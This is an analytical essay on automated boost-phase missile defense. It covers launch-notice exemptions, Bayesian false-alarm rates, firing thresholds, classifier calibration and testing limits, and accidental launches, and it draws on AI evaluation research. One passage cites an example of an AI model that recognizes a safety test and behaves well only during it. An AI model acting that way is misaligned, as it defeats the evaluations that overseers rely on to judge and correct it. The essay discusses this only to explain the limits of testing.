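Exempting announced launches would protect many ordinary space launches but leave this opening. Automation could make the opening easier to exploit. A suspicious officer can look more closely at a launch that meets every formal condition, but software following a fixed rule will spare it every time. An attacker who learned or guessed the rule could plan a launch to satisfy it. Without an exemption, though, the defense would have to identify satellite launches from their plumes and early trajectories alone. It would then either fire at some of them or hold fire so often that unannounced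 attacks also got through.

One compromise, suggested by Wright and Fetter, is for the United States to announce that it would tighten the exemption in a crisis and shoot down satellites launched without two days' notice. This would discourage a hastily prepared attack, but not one whose planners had published a notice in time. The policy could also endanger a satellite that a country launched in a hurry to replace one it had lost.

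The policy would also have to specify what happens when a launch is delayed. Restarting the two-day notice period after every amendment could make a harmless rocket with a faulty valve wait two more days, but if the period never restarted, an attacker could publish early and keep revising the notice. A short extension for the same rocket, with a limit on the number of extensions, might be tolerable for launch companies and would at least prevent a country from keeping a notice open indefinitely.

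Wright and Fetter also propose that the United States, Russia and China agree to give strict advance notice of satellite launches during crises and to ban flight tests that would demonstrate a FOBS capability. Without such tests, a country might not trust its warheads to survive re-entry from orbit, and other countries would probably detect any test that included re-entry. Neither agreement would rule out an attack, but the notice rule would also protect innocent launches, so it seems worth having even if the attack it is meant to prevent remains unlikely.

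### Sharing data and inspecting payloads

After the 1995 incident, some analysts proposed that the United States share its warning data with Russia or help repair Russia's own system. An analysis from the Cato Institute argued that Russia's satellites had reassured its leaders in 1995 but had since decayed, so another false alarm might lead to a Russian launch. It urged the Bush administration to help Russia obtain reliable warning satellites.

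Podvig (2006) argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that exchanging warning data in real time was more likely to increase the chance of an accident than to reduce it. *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It* makes a related argument against repairing the Russian warning system, because the system played at most a marginal role. On this reasoning, a false alarm is less dangerous when leaders do not rely on the system that produced it, and better data could lead them to rely on it more.

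That argument is much weaker for a boost-phase defense, which is designed to rely on warning data. Worse data would not make its operators more cautious unless someone also changed the conditions for firing. It is harder to work out what another country could usefully send in the available time. A launch center could send an automatic message at liftoff that identified the rocket and the notice it was flying under. In the example of the faulty valve, such a message would have identified the late rocket to the defender's software as the one already announced.

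But an attacker could send the same message. A liftoff signal would help with innocent launches that miss their window or whose notices get lost, but it would add no evidence about the payload. The defender would also need a rule for an announced rocket whose signal never arrived. If the defender intercepted such rockets, a country could lose its satellite because of a broken communications link.

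Inspecting the payload before launch would deal with the disguised weapon more directly. Wright and Fetter report that no one has developed a technical way to tell whether a satellite carries a nuclear warhead, though researchers have proposed ways to examine suspicious satellites. This should be easier on the ground, where inspectors can get close. Under New START, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was not a nuclear warhead. They might be able to check a satellite in a similar way before technicians enclosed it in the rocket's nose.

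Governments would find payload inspections intrusive, especially for secret military satellites. Inspectors would have to seal or watch the payload until liftoff, or the owner could swap it after they left. An agreement with China and Russia would presumably have to be mutual. The United States launched 193 space rockets in 2025, far more than the other two combined, so it would have to open more launches to foreign inspectors than it got to inspect. A defense would still need a rule for countries that refused inspections, and North Korea seems unlikely to let anyone examine its satellites.

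## How confident a classifier must be before it fires

At 75 seconds, a defense may have an estimated launch site, part of a plume recording, a short track and perhaps a matching launch notice. None of these proves what the rocket is. A classifier, software that sorts cases into categories, would have to combine them into a single judgment, and a standing order to fire would have to specify how confident that judgment must be. Even a classifier that is right about 999 launches in every 1,000 can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, because harmless launches are so much more common than attacks.

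### Why most alarms can be false

China made 93 orbital launches in 2025 and Russia made 17, including failures, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. Starlust's *2025 marked a record-breaking year for global space launches* reproduces a table that lists 92 for China. By BryceTech's count, an American defense would have to leave 110 orbital launches alone each year, plus any missile tests.

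Suppose that China or Russia attacks the United States once a century with a single rocket, and that the classifier raises an alarm for 99 percent of attacks and 0.1 percent of harmless launches. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published error rates for a real system. Over a century, the classifier would classify 11,000 harmless launches and one attack. It would raise about 11 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 true ones. Only about 8 percent of its alarms (0.99 out of 11.99) would therefore be true.

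Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form. If P(X | Y) means the probability of X given Y, then:

**P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)**

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an alarm is in an attack than in a harmless launch. Here the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.001, or 990. The base rate gives starting odds of 1 to 11,000, and an alarm raises them to 990 to 11,000, or about 1 to 11.

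If the defense fired at every alarm, it would mistakenly engage a launch about once every nine years. A Chinese defense with the same error rate would do so about once every five years, because American companies made 193 launches in 2025. The nine-year interval is shrinking as Chinese launches increase. ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026) counts 70 Chinese launches in the first nine months of 2026, 19 percent more than a year earlier.

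Better detection of attacks would hardly change the 8 percent chance that an alarm is real, because even a classifier that caught every attack would raise 11 false alarms a century. A lower false-alarm rate would help much more, and so would launch notices. If the defense could clear 95 percent of the 110 launches by matching them to notices, the classifier would have to judge only five or six harmless launches a year. At the same error rate, a mistaken engagement would come about once in 180 years, and an alarm would be real about 64 percent of the time. This assumes that the attacker has not announced the attack as a harmless launch, and that the remaining launches are no harder to classify than the others. The second assumption is doubtful, because many of the remaining launches would be late, off course or secret.

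The attack rate is the least certain number in the calculation. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, used two centuries of wars between states to estimate that NATO has an 8.8 percent chance of attack in any given year. Using that figure instead of one attack a century would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 8 percent to 44 percent. But none of the wars in their data began with an ICBM, so the figure is probably far too high for this purpose. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* explains more generally that, with so little evidence, the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule are uncertain.

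### How a crisis changes the odds

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American forces spent 30 days on heightened alert. Suppose a similar month carries a 1 percent chance of attack. At the 2025 rate, China and Russia would make about nine satellite launches in that month, so before classification, the odds that any one launch is an attack are roughly 1 to 900. The same classifier's alarm would then be real about half the time. The table shows how the probability that an alarm is real depends on the false-alarm rate and the level of danger, assuming the classifier detects 99 percent of attacks.

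| False-alarm rate | Alarm is real: one attack a century | Alarm is real: month with a 1% chance of attack | Alarm is real: month with a 10% chance of attack | Average time between mistaken engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 10% | 52% | 11 months |
| **0.1%** | **8%** | **52%** | **92%** | **9 years** |
| 0.01% | 47% | 92% | 99% | 91 years |

Taking an alarm more seriously in a crisis is therefore reasonable, but the adjustment can easily be too large. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD, the American-Canadian warning command, judged possible attacks. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the other side's intentions. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence, so international tension plus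 one false alarm could have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way.

In the example above, the crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 12, while the classifier's alarm multiplies them by 990. Giving the two equal weight would greatly overstate the crisis as evidence about a particular rocket. The crisis raises the odds for all nine of the month's launches but doesn't help identify which of them, if any, is the attack.

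According to Barrett and colleagues, the American system also required less evidence in a crisis. One sensor was then enough for high confidence, and NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. A boost-phase defense that copied this rule could treat a broken satellite as evidence that the next rocket launched was part of an attack.

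Someone would also have to update the odds before the launch, because 75 seconds leaves no time to reassess the international situation. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models similar work by an intelligence analyst, who revises the probability of a threat as a crisis develops and weighs the risk of a false alert against that of a missed one. For a boost-phase defense, officials would enter the updated probability into the system each day or week. If they forgot to lower it after a crisis, the defense would continue to fire on weaker evidence than it should.

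### Weighing the harms

Alarms can be worth heeding even when most of them are false. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of fire alarms, which are mostly false but cause little trouble compared with the lives that a real one saves. The United States has also tolerated many false alarms in its nuclear warning system. Barrett and colleagues report that between 1977 and 1983 American crews held 43 to 255 conferences a year to review possible missile warnings. Each year, either none or two led to the next level of review, and none is known to have reached the highest. The early reviews could be frequent because people checked each warning before anyone acted on it, whereas an alarm in automated boost-phase defense would launch an interceptor.

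The decision to fire depends on the expected harm on each side. Let p be the probability that the rocket is attacking, given all the evidence. Let A be the harm the missile would do if nobody stopped it, M the harm from a mistaken engagement, and k the probability that the interceptor works. Firing prevents an expected harm of p × k × A and causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × M. It is the better choice when the first is larger, which happens when:

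**p > M / (M + kA)**

The table gives this threshold for several values.

| Harm of a mistaken engagement | Interceptor works 90% of the time | Interceptor works 50% of the time | Interceptor works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 of the attack's harm | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1/100 of the attack's harm | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 1/10 of the attack's harm | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| Equal to the attack's harm | 53% | 67% | 83% |

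An alarm with an 8 percent chance of being real would justify firing in the first two rows but not in the others. If the worst result of a mistake were a destroyed satellite and a furious government, the harm would be tiny compared with the loss of a city, and the defense should fire even though the rocket would be harmless 92 times in 100. This is the best argument for a low threshold, and it is sound as long as mistakes do no more harm than that.

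Some Chinese rockets carry astronauts, and a mistaken engagement could kill them. It could also lead the government that launched the rocket to think that a war has begun. If a mistaken engagement had a 1 percent chance of starting a war 100 times as destructive as the single missile, the expected harm from the mistake (M) would equal the harm from the missile (A). The confidence threshold for firing would then be at least 53 percent, even with a good interceptor. This result depends heavily on the 1 percent figure, which is about as hard to estimate as the chance of an attack.

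A less reliable interceptor raises the threshold because the defender runs the full risk of a mistake for a smaller chance of stopping the missile. This assumes that a mistaken shot does the same harm whether it hits or misses. If a missed shot at a satellite launcher did no harm, k would multiply both the expected harm and the expected benefit of firing, and would cancel out. But the other country might detect the interceptor and treat a miss as an attack, so reliability probably does affect the threshold. Later layers of defense also raise it. If interceptors in Alaska would stop half of the missiles that got past the boost-phase defense, firing early would prevent only half as much harm, which raises the threshold as much as halving k would.

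Equivalently, the defense should fire when the likelihood ratio exceeds M/(kA) times the pre-alarm odds against an attack. If a mistaken engagement does a tenth as much harm as an attack and the interceptor works half the time, M/(kA) is 0.2. With one attack a century, the likelihood ratio must exceed 2,200, and the example classifier's 990 is too low. In the month with a 1 percent chance of attack, the threshold drops to about 180, so the same alarm justifies firing.

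*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out a practical advantage of this form. The likelihood ratio depends on what attacks and harmless launches look like, not on how common attacks are or how harmful errors would be. Engineers could therefore estimate it once, and political leaders could adjust the threshold without retraining the classifier. However, a crisis may also change what launches look like, and the old likelihood ratio would then be wrong. For example, a government might rush to launch a replacement for a lost satellite from an unusual site, or an attacker might imitate a satellite launch.

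### How many launches it takes to measure an error rate

To use any of these formulas, the defender needs to know the false-alarm rate, and a low rate is hard to measure. If the true rate is ε, the probability of N launches in a row without a false alarm is (1 − ε)^N. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below ε, testers need enough launches without a false alarm to bring this probability down to 5 percent. For small ε, that takes about 3/ε launches, an approximation known as the rule of three.

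*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 error-free trials, or 27 years at 110 launches a year. A single error would raise this to about 4,700 launches, or 43 years. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 270 years even without an error.

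Testers could save time by replaying old recordings. *Satellite statistics*, from Jonathan's Space Pages, lists about 7,400 attempts to reach orbit since the start of the space age, and American infrared satellites have been observing launches since 1970. Their recordings might include enough launches for the first test. But the early satellites scanned slowly and had a poor view of low altitudes, so their recordings would not show how the classifier performs with a modern sensor. Many of the rockets are also no longer in use. The developers would want the best recent recordings for training, and recordings used for training can't fairly test the classifier.

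They could also include launches by every country. BryceTech counted 325 launches in 2025, and at that rate 2,995 launches would take only about nine years. But Starlust attributes 165 of that year's launches to the Falcon 9. A classifier that recognizes one Falcon 9 will probably recognize the next, so a hundred Falcon 9 launches provide much less evidence than launches of a hundred different types of rocket.

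Kaur gives a standard correction for such clusters, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 27-year test would take more than 90 years. The correction is approximate, but clustering always makes an error-free record less informative.

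*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when to let AI agents act without human approval, identifies two further problems that apply here. One is that an error rate measured under human review may not hold without that review. During a trial, staff might correct a mistyped launch notice or restart a frozen track before the classifier finishes, so the measured error rate would partly reflect their work.

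A low limit on errors per launch can still allow a high chance of error over the system's lifetime. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 harmless launches, a defense that judges 110 such launches a year has a 67 percent chance of at least one mistaken engagement within ten years. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 110,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate would take about 3,000 years of Chinese and Russian launches.

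The detection rate is even harder to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 1 percent of attacks, it would have to identify 299 attacks without missing one, and nobody has attacked the United States with an ICBM. Engineers can use missile tests as substitutes, but tests flown on steep trajectories or toward a country's own test range don't show what its attack would look like.

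### What simulated launches can add

A simulator can produce 3,000 or even 3 million launches in an afternoon. If a classifier makes no errors on them, the rule of three gives a very low upper limit on its error rate, but only for launches drawn from the same simulator. López García's trajectory classifier, for example, made no errors on 1,000 simulated launches at some altitudes. If the trials were independent, the upper limit on its error rate at those altitudes would be about 0.3 percent.

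Kaur explains why such a result may not carry over to real use. A classifier that fails only on one kind of case could make no errors in a test where that case is very rare, then fail most of the time in real use, where it is common. Without some reason to think that the test cases resemble the real ones, an error-free test sets no upper limit on the error rate in use. Patriot air-defense batteries had undergone years of testing before they shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

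Simulation is still useful for finding failures. If a classifier mistakes a simulated Minotaur for an ICBM, engineers can check for the same mistake using real recordings. They can also vary cloud, sensor noise and engine performance far more widely than these would vary in a few years of real launches. Passing a simulated test is much weaker evidence that the classifier is reliable, especially at error rates as low as 1 in 1,000, because the simulator may leave out the unusual events that cause such rare errors. Running more simulations will not reveal how the classifier handles an engine failure that the programmers did not think of.

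### Confidence scores and calibration

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, and a standing order could require a score of, say, 99 percent before the system fires. Such a threshold is useful only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that answers with 99 percent confidence are correct 99 percent of the time.

Even a well-calibrated score depends on the mix of cases in the training data. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and satellite launchers, as in López García's database. A score of 99 percent then means odds of 99 to 1 that the launch is a missile, provided both kinds are equally common. If one launch in about 11,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 11,000, and the probability of an attack is 0.9 percent. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which deals with medical classifiers, gives a formula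 for correcting the score in this way before comparing it with a threshold that reflects how much harm each kind of error does.

The best-known false alarm in nuclear warning came in 1983, when the Soviet Union's Oko satellites reported five American ICBM launches that had not happened. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later said that the automated system had reported the strike with the "highest" confidence. He judged it to be a false alarm. No American attack ever came, so every alarm the system gave at that confidence level was false.

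Bad viewing conditions can make modern classifiers overconfident too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image-recognition models on satellite and aerial pictures of the ground, adding simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise at five severity levels. As conditions got worse, the models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence. At the heaviest cloud level, they averaged only 15 percent accuracy but were still confident enough to answer almost every time.

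The common remedies did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's scores by a single factor, which engineers choose using clear images. In moderate cloud, it left the average gap between confidence and accuracy at 40 percentage points for the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images. Combining several models helped somewhat but left large errors. A third method roughly halved the gap in heavy cloud but tripled it in clear weather.

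Lehmann and colleagues also withheld the models' answers when confidence was low. This removed many errors in clear conditions but almost none in heavy cloud, where the wrong answers had high confidence scores. A rule to hold fire in boost-phase defense when the classifier is unsure would fail in the same way if the classifier gave wrong answers with high confidence.

These tests used still images of land, not moving points of infrared light, and the researchers trained only a small final layer of each model. A missile classifier trained from the start on cloudy recordings might do better. The study suggests that developers should measure calibration separately for each kind of weather and sensor fault, since a good average could hide dangerously poor calibration in one of them. They could also program the defense to hold fire when a check independent of the classifier's score found that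 the sensor data looked unlike the training data. Lehmann and colleagues consider such checks promising, but it is still unknown whether they would produce well-calibrated predictions.

### Rockets the classifier has not met

A new rocket's first flight has no match in any archive, and new rockets are common enough for this to matter. In 2025, seven private Chinese companies flew eight types of rocket, according to Aviation Week, and two more types flew under partnerships between companies and the government.

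The usual way of calculating confidence works badly for unfamiliar rockets. Many classifiers divide 100 percent among the categories they know, so the score shows which known category fits best, even if none fits well. A new solid-fuel satellite launcher that looked a little more like an ICBM than any known launcher could get a very high ICBM score.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measured this effect with photographs of aircraft. They trained classifiers on 50 aircraft variants and tested them on 50 others. Replacing an older image-processing network with a newer one raised accuracy on the familiar variants from 10 to 50 percent. But among the unfamiliar aircraft that received at least 90 percent confidence, the share that the classifier accepted as a known variant also rose, from 48 to 87 percent. A more capable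 model can therefore be more dangerous on unfamiliar inputs if the defense relies on its confidence alone.

Their remedy is to make the best-fitting category pass further tests. For example, the new case must lie close to that category's training examples, and no other category may fit nearly as well. Only the weakest of these results counts. The method also checks whether the case resembles the training data as a whole. It cut the 87 percent to 7 percent but also rejected 70 percent of the familiar aircraft. A missile classifier that did the same would label most ordinary satellite launchers "unknown", and the standing order's rule for unknown rockets would then decide most cases.

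The defender can at least estimate the chance that the next launch will use a new type of rocket. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates this chance as the share of observations that belong to a type seen exactly once. If 5 of a year's 110 launches used rockets that had flown only once, the estimate would be about 5 percent. If the classifier then mistook one new rocket in 20 for an attack, new rockets alone would produce a false-alarm rate of more than 0.2 percent, twice the rate in the example above.

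*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from new types to new kinds of failure. Its method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next trial will reveal a failure unlike any seen before. This limit remains valid even if testers check it after every trial and stop as soon as it is low enough, whereas an ordinary confidence limit does not, because testers may stop when chance has made it too low.

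The method would suit a long trial in which the classifier judged real launches without controlling any weapons. Its basic version assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the test cases, and an extension allows for known differences between the two. Launch companies change the mix every year by introducing new rockets, and an attacker would choose a kind of launch that the tests had missed.

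### Do several cues solve the problem?

The best reply to these difficulties is that a defense can combine several cues. Suppose that the launch site, the plume and the trajectory each look suspicious in 10 percent of harmless launches and 99.7 percent of attacks. If the errors are independent, all three look suspicious in only 0.1 percent of harmless launches but in 99 percent of attacks. Three mediocre cues would be enough to build the classifier in the first example, and a fourth like them would cut false alarms by another factor of ten. Engineers could also test each cue separately, which takes far fewer launches than testing for a combined error rate of 1 in 1,000.

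The arithmetic holds only if the cues err independently. Suppose that in one harmless launch out of 100, a common cause makes all the cues look suspicious together. The false-alarm rate then rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, and a mistaken engagement comes every ten months instead of every nine years. Adding more cues with the same weakness could never bring the rate below 1 percent. Testing each cue separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still have an error rate of about 10 percent.

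Several cues can share a cause. The plume reading, the track and the estimated launch site all depend on the same infrared sensors, so a sensor fault could corrupt all three. The rocket's fuel can also affect several cues. Suppose that solid fuel is ten times as common among attacking missiles as among harmless rockets, and that the plume's spectrum and the rapid acceleration both suggest solid fuel. Counting each observation as a likelihood ratio of 10 and multiplying them gives 100, but both point to the same fact, which supports a ratio of only 10. A Minotaur carrying a satellite would produce both observations. Software that adds up evidence every second, as López García's does, can make a similar mistake by counting one persistent feature many times.

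Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. Kaur notes that when several sources of evidence pass through one bottleneck, they cannot together provide more information than it lets through. Kaur's example is an AI model that recognizes a safety test and behaves well throughout it. A government that disguises a weapon as a satellite launch creates a similar bottleneck. One plan determines the launch site, booster, heading and notice, so four reassuring cues may provide little more evidence than one.

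Launch notices are still the most useful independent cue for identifying innocent launches, since a cloud that hides the plume does not affect a notice sent the day before. Radar would provide a different kind of independence because it relies on a different physical effect. Wright and Fetter report that under current doctrine the United States can launch its silo-based missiles on warning only if both satellites and radar have detected the attack. A boost-phase defense would have to fire before that confirmation arrived, so it could not meet the US standard of evidence for nuclear retaliation.

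The defense could compensate by requiring every available cue to indicate an attack before it fired. This would prevent one very strong cue from outweighing a clear sign that the rocket was harmless, but the defense would also miss more attacks. If three independent cues each indicated an attack for 90 percent of attacking missiles, all three would do so for only 73 percent, and the defense would not fire at the rest.

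## Accidental and unauthorized single launches

Even a perfect classifier could not distinguish an accidental launch of a long-range ballistic missile from the first shot of an attack. It would correctly identify the rocket as a missile in both cases. The accidentally launched missile would rise from a missile base or a patrolling submarine, follow an ordinary missile's path and match no launch notice, and it might carry live nuclear warheads. The only difference would be that nobody with the authority to order the launch had done so, which sensors cannot detect.

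A standing order therefore cannot give software a usable way to treat accidents differently at 75 seconds. If the defense fires at lone missiles, it will fire at accidental ones too. That may save a city, but the missile may be unarmed or heading for empty ocean, and its owners may be trying to explain what has happened.

An accidental launch is very unlikely, because the silo lid would have to open, the engines ignite and the missile's restraints release, all without an order. American silo crews also need a code from higher command to unlock the warheads, and two officers have to turn their launch keys at the same moment. In an unauthorized launch, however, the people involved may know how to get around these barriers. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) reported in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* that Russia's control equipment frequently malfunctioned. They also cited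 a CIA warning that some Russian submarine crews might be able to fire without codes from Moscow.

### From Nunn's proposal to Golden Dome

Stopping accidental and unauthorized launches has been an argument for missile defense since at least the Nixon administration. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Nixon wanted a 12-site system that could counter small threats, including these launches.

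Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, made the best-known proposal of this kind in January 1988. He suggested that President Reagan's missile defense program explore an Accidental Launch Protection System, a small defense against a few stray missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *In Too Deep* reports that he criticized Reagan's much larger plan for defenses in space in the same speech. A version that stayed within the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have placed up to 100 ground-based interceptors in North Dakota and was estimated to cost $10 billion to $16 billion. According to Reason's *Nunn's Right—Let's Defend*, liberals attacked Nunn for departing from arms-control orthodoxy, while conservatives thought his plan too limited to do any good.

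Nunn's interceptors would have met the warheads in midcourse, so the defender would have had minutes rather than seconds to find out what was happening. The next plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), included interceptors that would have had to fire much sooner. President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI toward GPALS in January 1991. *The President's New Focus for SDI* (1991), a paper from SDIO, the Pentagon office in charge, describes a defense against up to a few hundred warheads from a deliberate, accidental or unauthorized launch. SDIO cited political instability in the Soviet Union as one reason for the change. Of the estimated $46 billion cost, $11 billion was for Brilliant Pebbles, small autonomous interceptors in orbit.

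Orbiting interceptors have advantages against an accidental launch. They can hit a missile before it releases its warheads, and the Soviet SS-18 carried ten. They can also reach missiles launched from parts of the ocean that a single site in North Dakota could not cover.

The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin nevertheless opposed the approach in a letter to Congress. In an appendix, Garwin (1991) wrote that an unauthorized launch was as likely to involve a submarine's entire load of missiles as a single one. A constellation would struggle against such a salvo because so few of its interceptors would be in reach at once. Garwin also expected the Soviet Union to respond to the defense by adding countermeasures to its missiles. An accidentally launched missile would carry them too, so the defense might fail to stop even a single missile. Bethe and Garwin thought the United States would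 be safer if it helped the Soviet Union improve its launch controls.

SDIO expected no such reaction, because GPALS would be too small to fundamentally weaken Soviet retaliation. That may have been true of the planned system, but as Garwin pointed out, Soviet planners had no reason to believe it would stay that size.

Supporters also argue that a defense would give a president better options. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The ABM*, a president without one could respond to a mistaken Russian launch only by doing nothing or by assuming hostile intent and striking back. But a president could also investigate before deciding whether to retaliate, because a single missile could not destroy the American submarines at sea. Still, a president who had just lost a city might not believe the launch was an accident, and an intercept could prevent that situation.

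The same reasoning applies to Golden Dome, although accidents are not among its first priorities. A constellation that could stop one or two North Korean missiles should be able to stop one or two accidental ones if it covers the right latitudes. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) explain in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that a constellation needs fewer interceptors if it need not cover launches from the far north. North Korea lies south of about 43 degrees north, while Russia's ICBM bases are all north of 50. A cheaper constellation designed for North Korea might therefore offer little protection against an accidental launch from Russia, which keeps far more missiles ready to fire.

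### Whether the missile is armed and where it is going

Some missiles launched by accident would carry no warhead. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, reported that China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan stored their warheads separately from their missiles. That may no longer be true of all five countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* notes that India has increasingly sealed its missiles in canisters, which allow the warhead to stay attached.

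Russian and American missiles are armed, but they may have no target in the other country. On January 14, 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in Moscow that they would "detarget" their long-range nuclear missiles by May 30. Their declaration, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting*, promised that the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries. According to Waller's *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (1997), the stated purpose was to protect against an accidental or unauthorized strike. Waller complained to a House subcommittee that the Clinton administration soon presented the pledge as the end of the Russian missile threat.

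To carry out the pledge, American crews left the Trident and Peacekeeper missiles with no target data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The older Minuteman III's guidance computer needed a constant reference, so crews set those missiles to targets in the open ocean. They could restore the wartime targets within seconds or minutes.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*, supporters of detargeting said that an accidentally launched missile would no longer reach a strategic target. Critics answered that neither side could verify the other's settings and that crews could quickly reverse them. Blair and colleagues raised the more serious objection that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its primary wartime one. If so, the pledge protects Russia from an accidental American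 launch but does little to protect the United States from a Russian one. It probably does even less against an unauthorized launch, since people who can fire a missile may also be able to load a target.

Even if the missile were aimed at the ocean, a boost-phase defense could not take advantage of that, because at 75 seconds it might be unable to tell a missile bound for the Atlantic from one bound for New York. Lair and colleagues point out that hitting the booster does not necessarily destroy the warhead, which may fall short and explode in a populated area. An intercept could therefore cause a warhead headed for the sea to fall on land instead.

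These possibilities call for a small change in the earlier formula for when to fire. Let q be the probability that the missile is armed and heading for a place where it would do great harm. As before, A is that harm and k is the probability that the interceptor works. M is now the expected harm from the launching country's reaction to the intercept, which the defender risks whether or not the missile is dangerous. Firing is the better choice when:

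**q > M / (kA)**

Suppose the interceptor works half the time. If M is a hundredth of A, the defense should fire when q is above 2 percent. If M is a tenth of A, the threshold is 20 percent. If M is half of A or more, firing is never worthwhile, even when the missile is certain to be armed and heading for a city.

The answer depends heavily on what A includes. In the earlier example of a possible war 100 times as destructive as the missile, M equals the missile's own damage, and firing looks pointless. But if the destruction of a city had a 10 percent chance of starting the same war, A would be 11 times the missile's own damage, and the threshold would fall to about 18 percent. The case for holding fire is therefore much stronger if American leaders would believe the launch was an accident than if they would probably retaliate.

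### Explaining an accident in time

In an agreement of September 30, 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately, over the Washington-Moscow hotline, of an accidental or unauthorized incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk war. The country responsible must also make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage", as quoted in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990). China and North Korea are not parties to this agreement.

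The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which carry routine launch notices, offer a second channel. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that American staff keep the line open around the clock and translate messages immediately, and that the two centers test it every two hours. On September 11, 2001, the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the State Department used this channel to tell Moscow that the heightened American alert was not directed at Russia. This is a good precedent for explaining an alarming event, but Russia did not have to act on the message within seconds.

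Suppose that a Russian missile leaves its silo without an order and Russian commanders learn of it after 30 seconds. They take a minute to confirm that nobody ordered the launch and another minute to write a message. Transmission and translation take a third minute, and the American staff need 30 seconds to reach the missile defense crew. Even with these optimistic times for every step, the explanation arrives four minutes after launch. Lair and colleagues estimate that Russia's solid-fuel Topol burns for 186 seconds, so it would have burned out almost a minute earlier. An SS-18, which burns for 245 to 264 seconds, would be within half a minute of burnout. In either case, an interceptor fired at the first opportunity would already have hit or missed.

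A timely message that a launch was accidental would not necessarily be a reason to hold fire. It would be a reason not to retaliate, but an armed missile heading for a city is still worth stopping, and the country that launched it might even ask for an intercept. An attacker could also falsely report an accident to protect its first missile.

The country that owns the missile might not learn of the launch in time to notify anyone. Frankel wrote in 1990 that countries had only a partial ability to detect their own launches early. If Russian officers noticed American interceptors leaving orbit before they learned that their own missile had launched, they could mistake the intercept for the start of an attack.

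A midcourse defense would leave more time for an explanation. Waiting is also less risky against one accidental missile than against a large attack, because later interceptors would face fewer warheads. The defender would still have to find those warheads among any decoys.

### India's missile in Pakistan

On the evening of March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists reconstructed the flight from official statements and other public evidence. Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 18:43:43 local time, when it was 104 km inside India near the town of Sirsa. It flew southwest at 2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound, turned northwest after 70 to 80 km and crossed the border at 18:46:45. It crashed at 18:50:29 near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, 124 km from the border by Pakistan's account. The unarmed missile damaged property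 but injured no one.

The BrahMos is a cruise missile, which flies through the atmosphere under power instead of coasting through space, so it would not have been a target for a boost-phase defense against ICBMs. The incident is useful mainly as evidence of how two nuclear-armed governments behave after an accidental launch.

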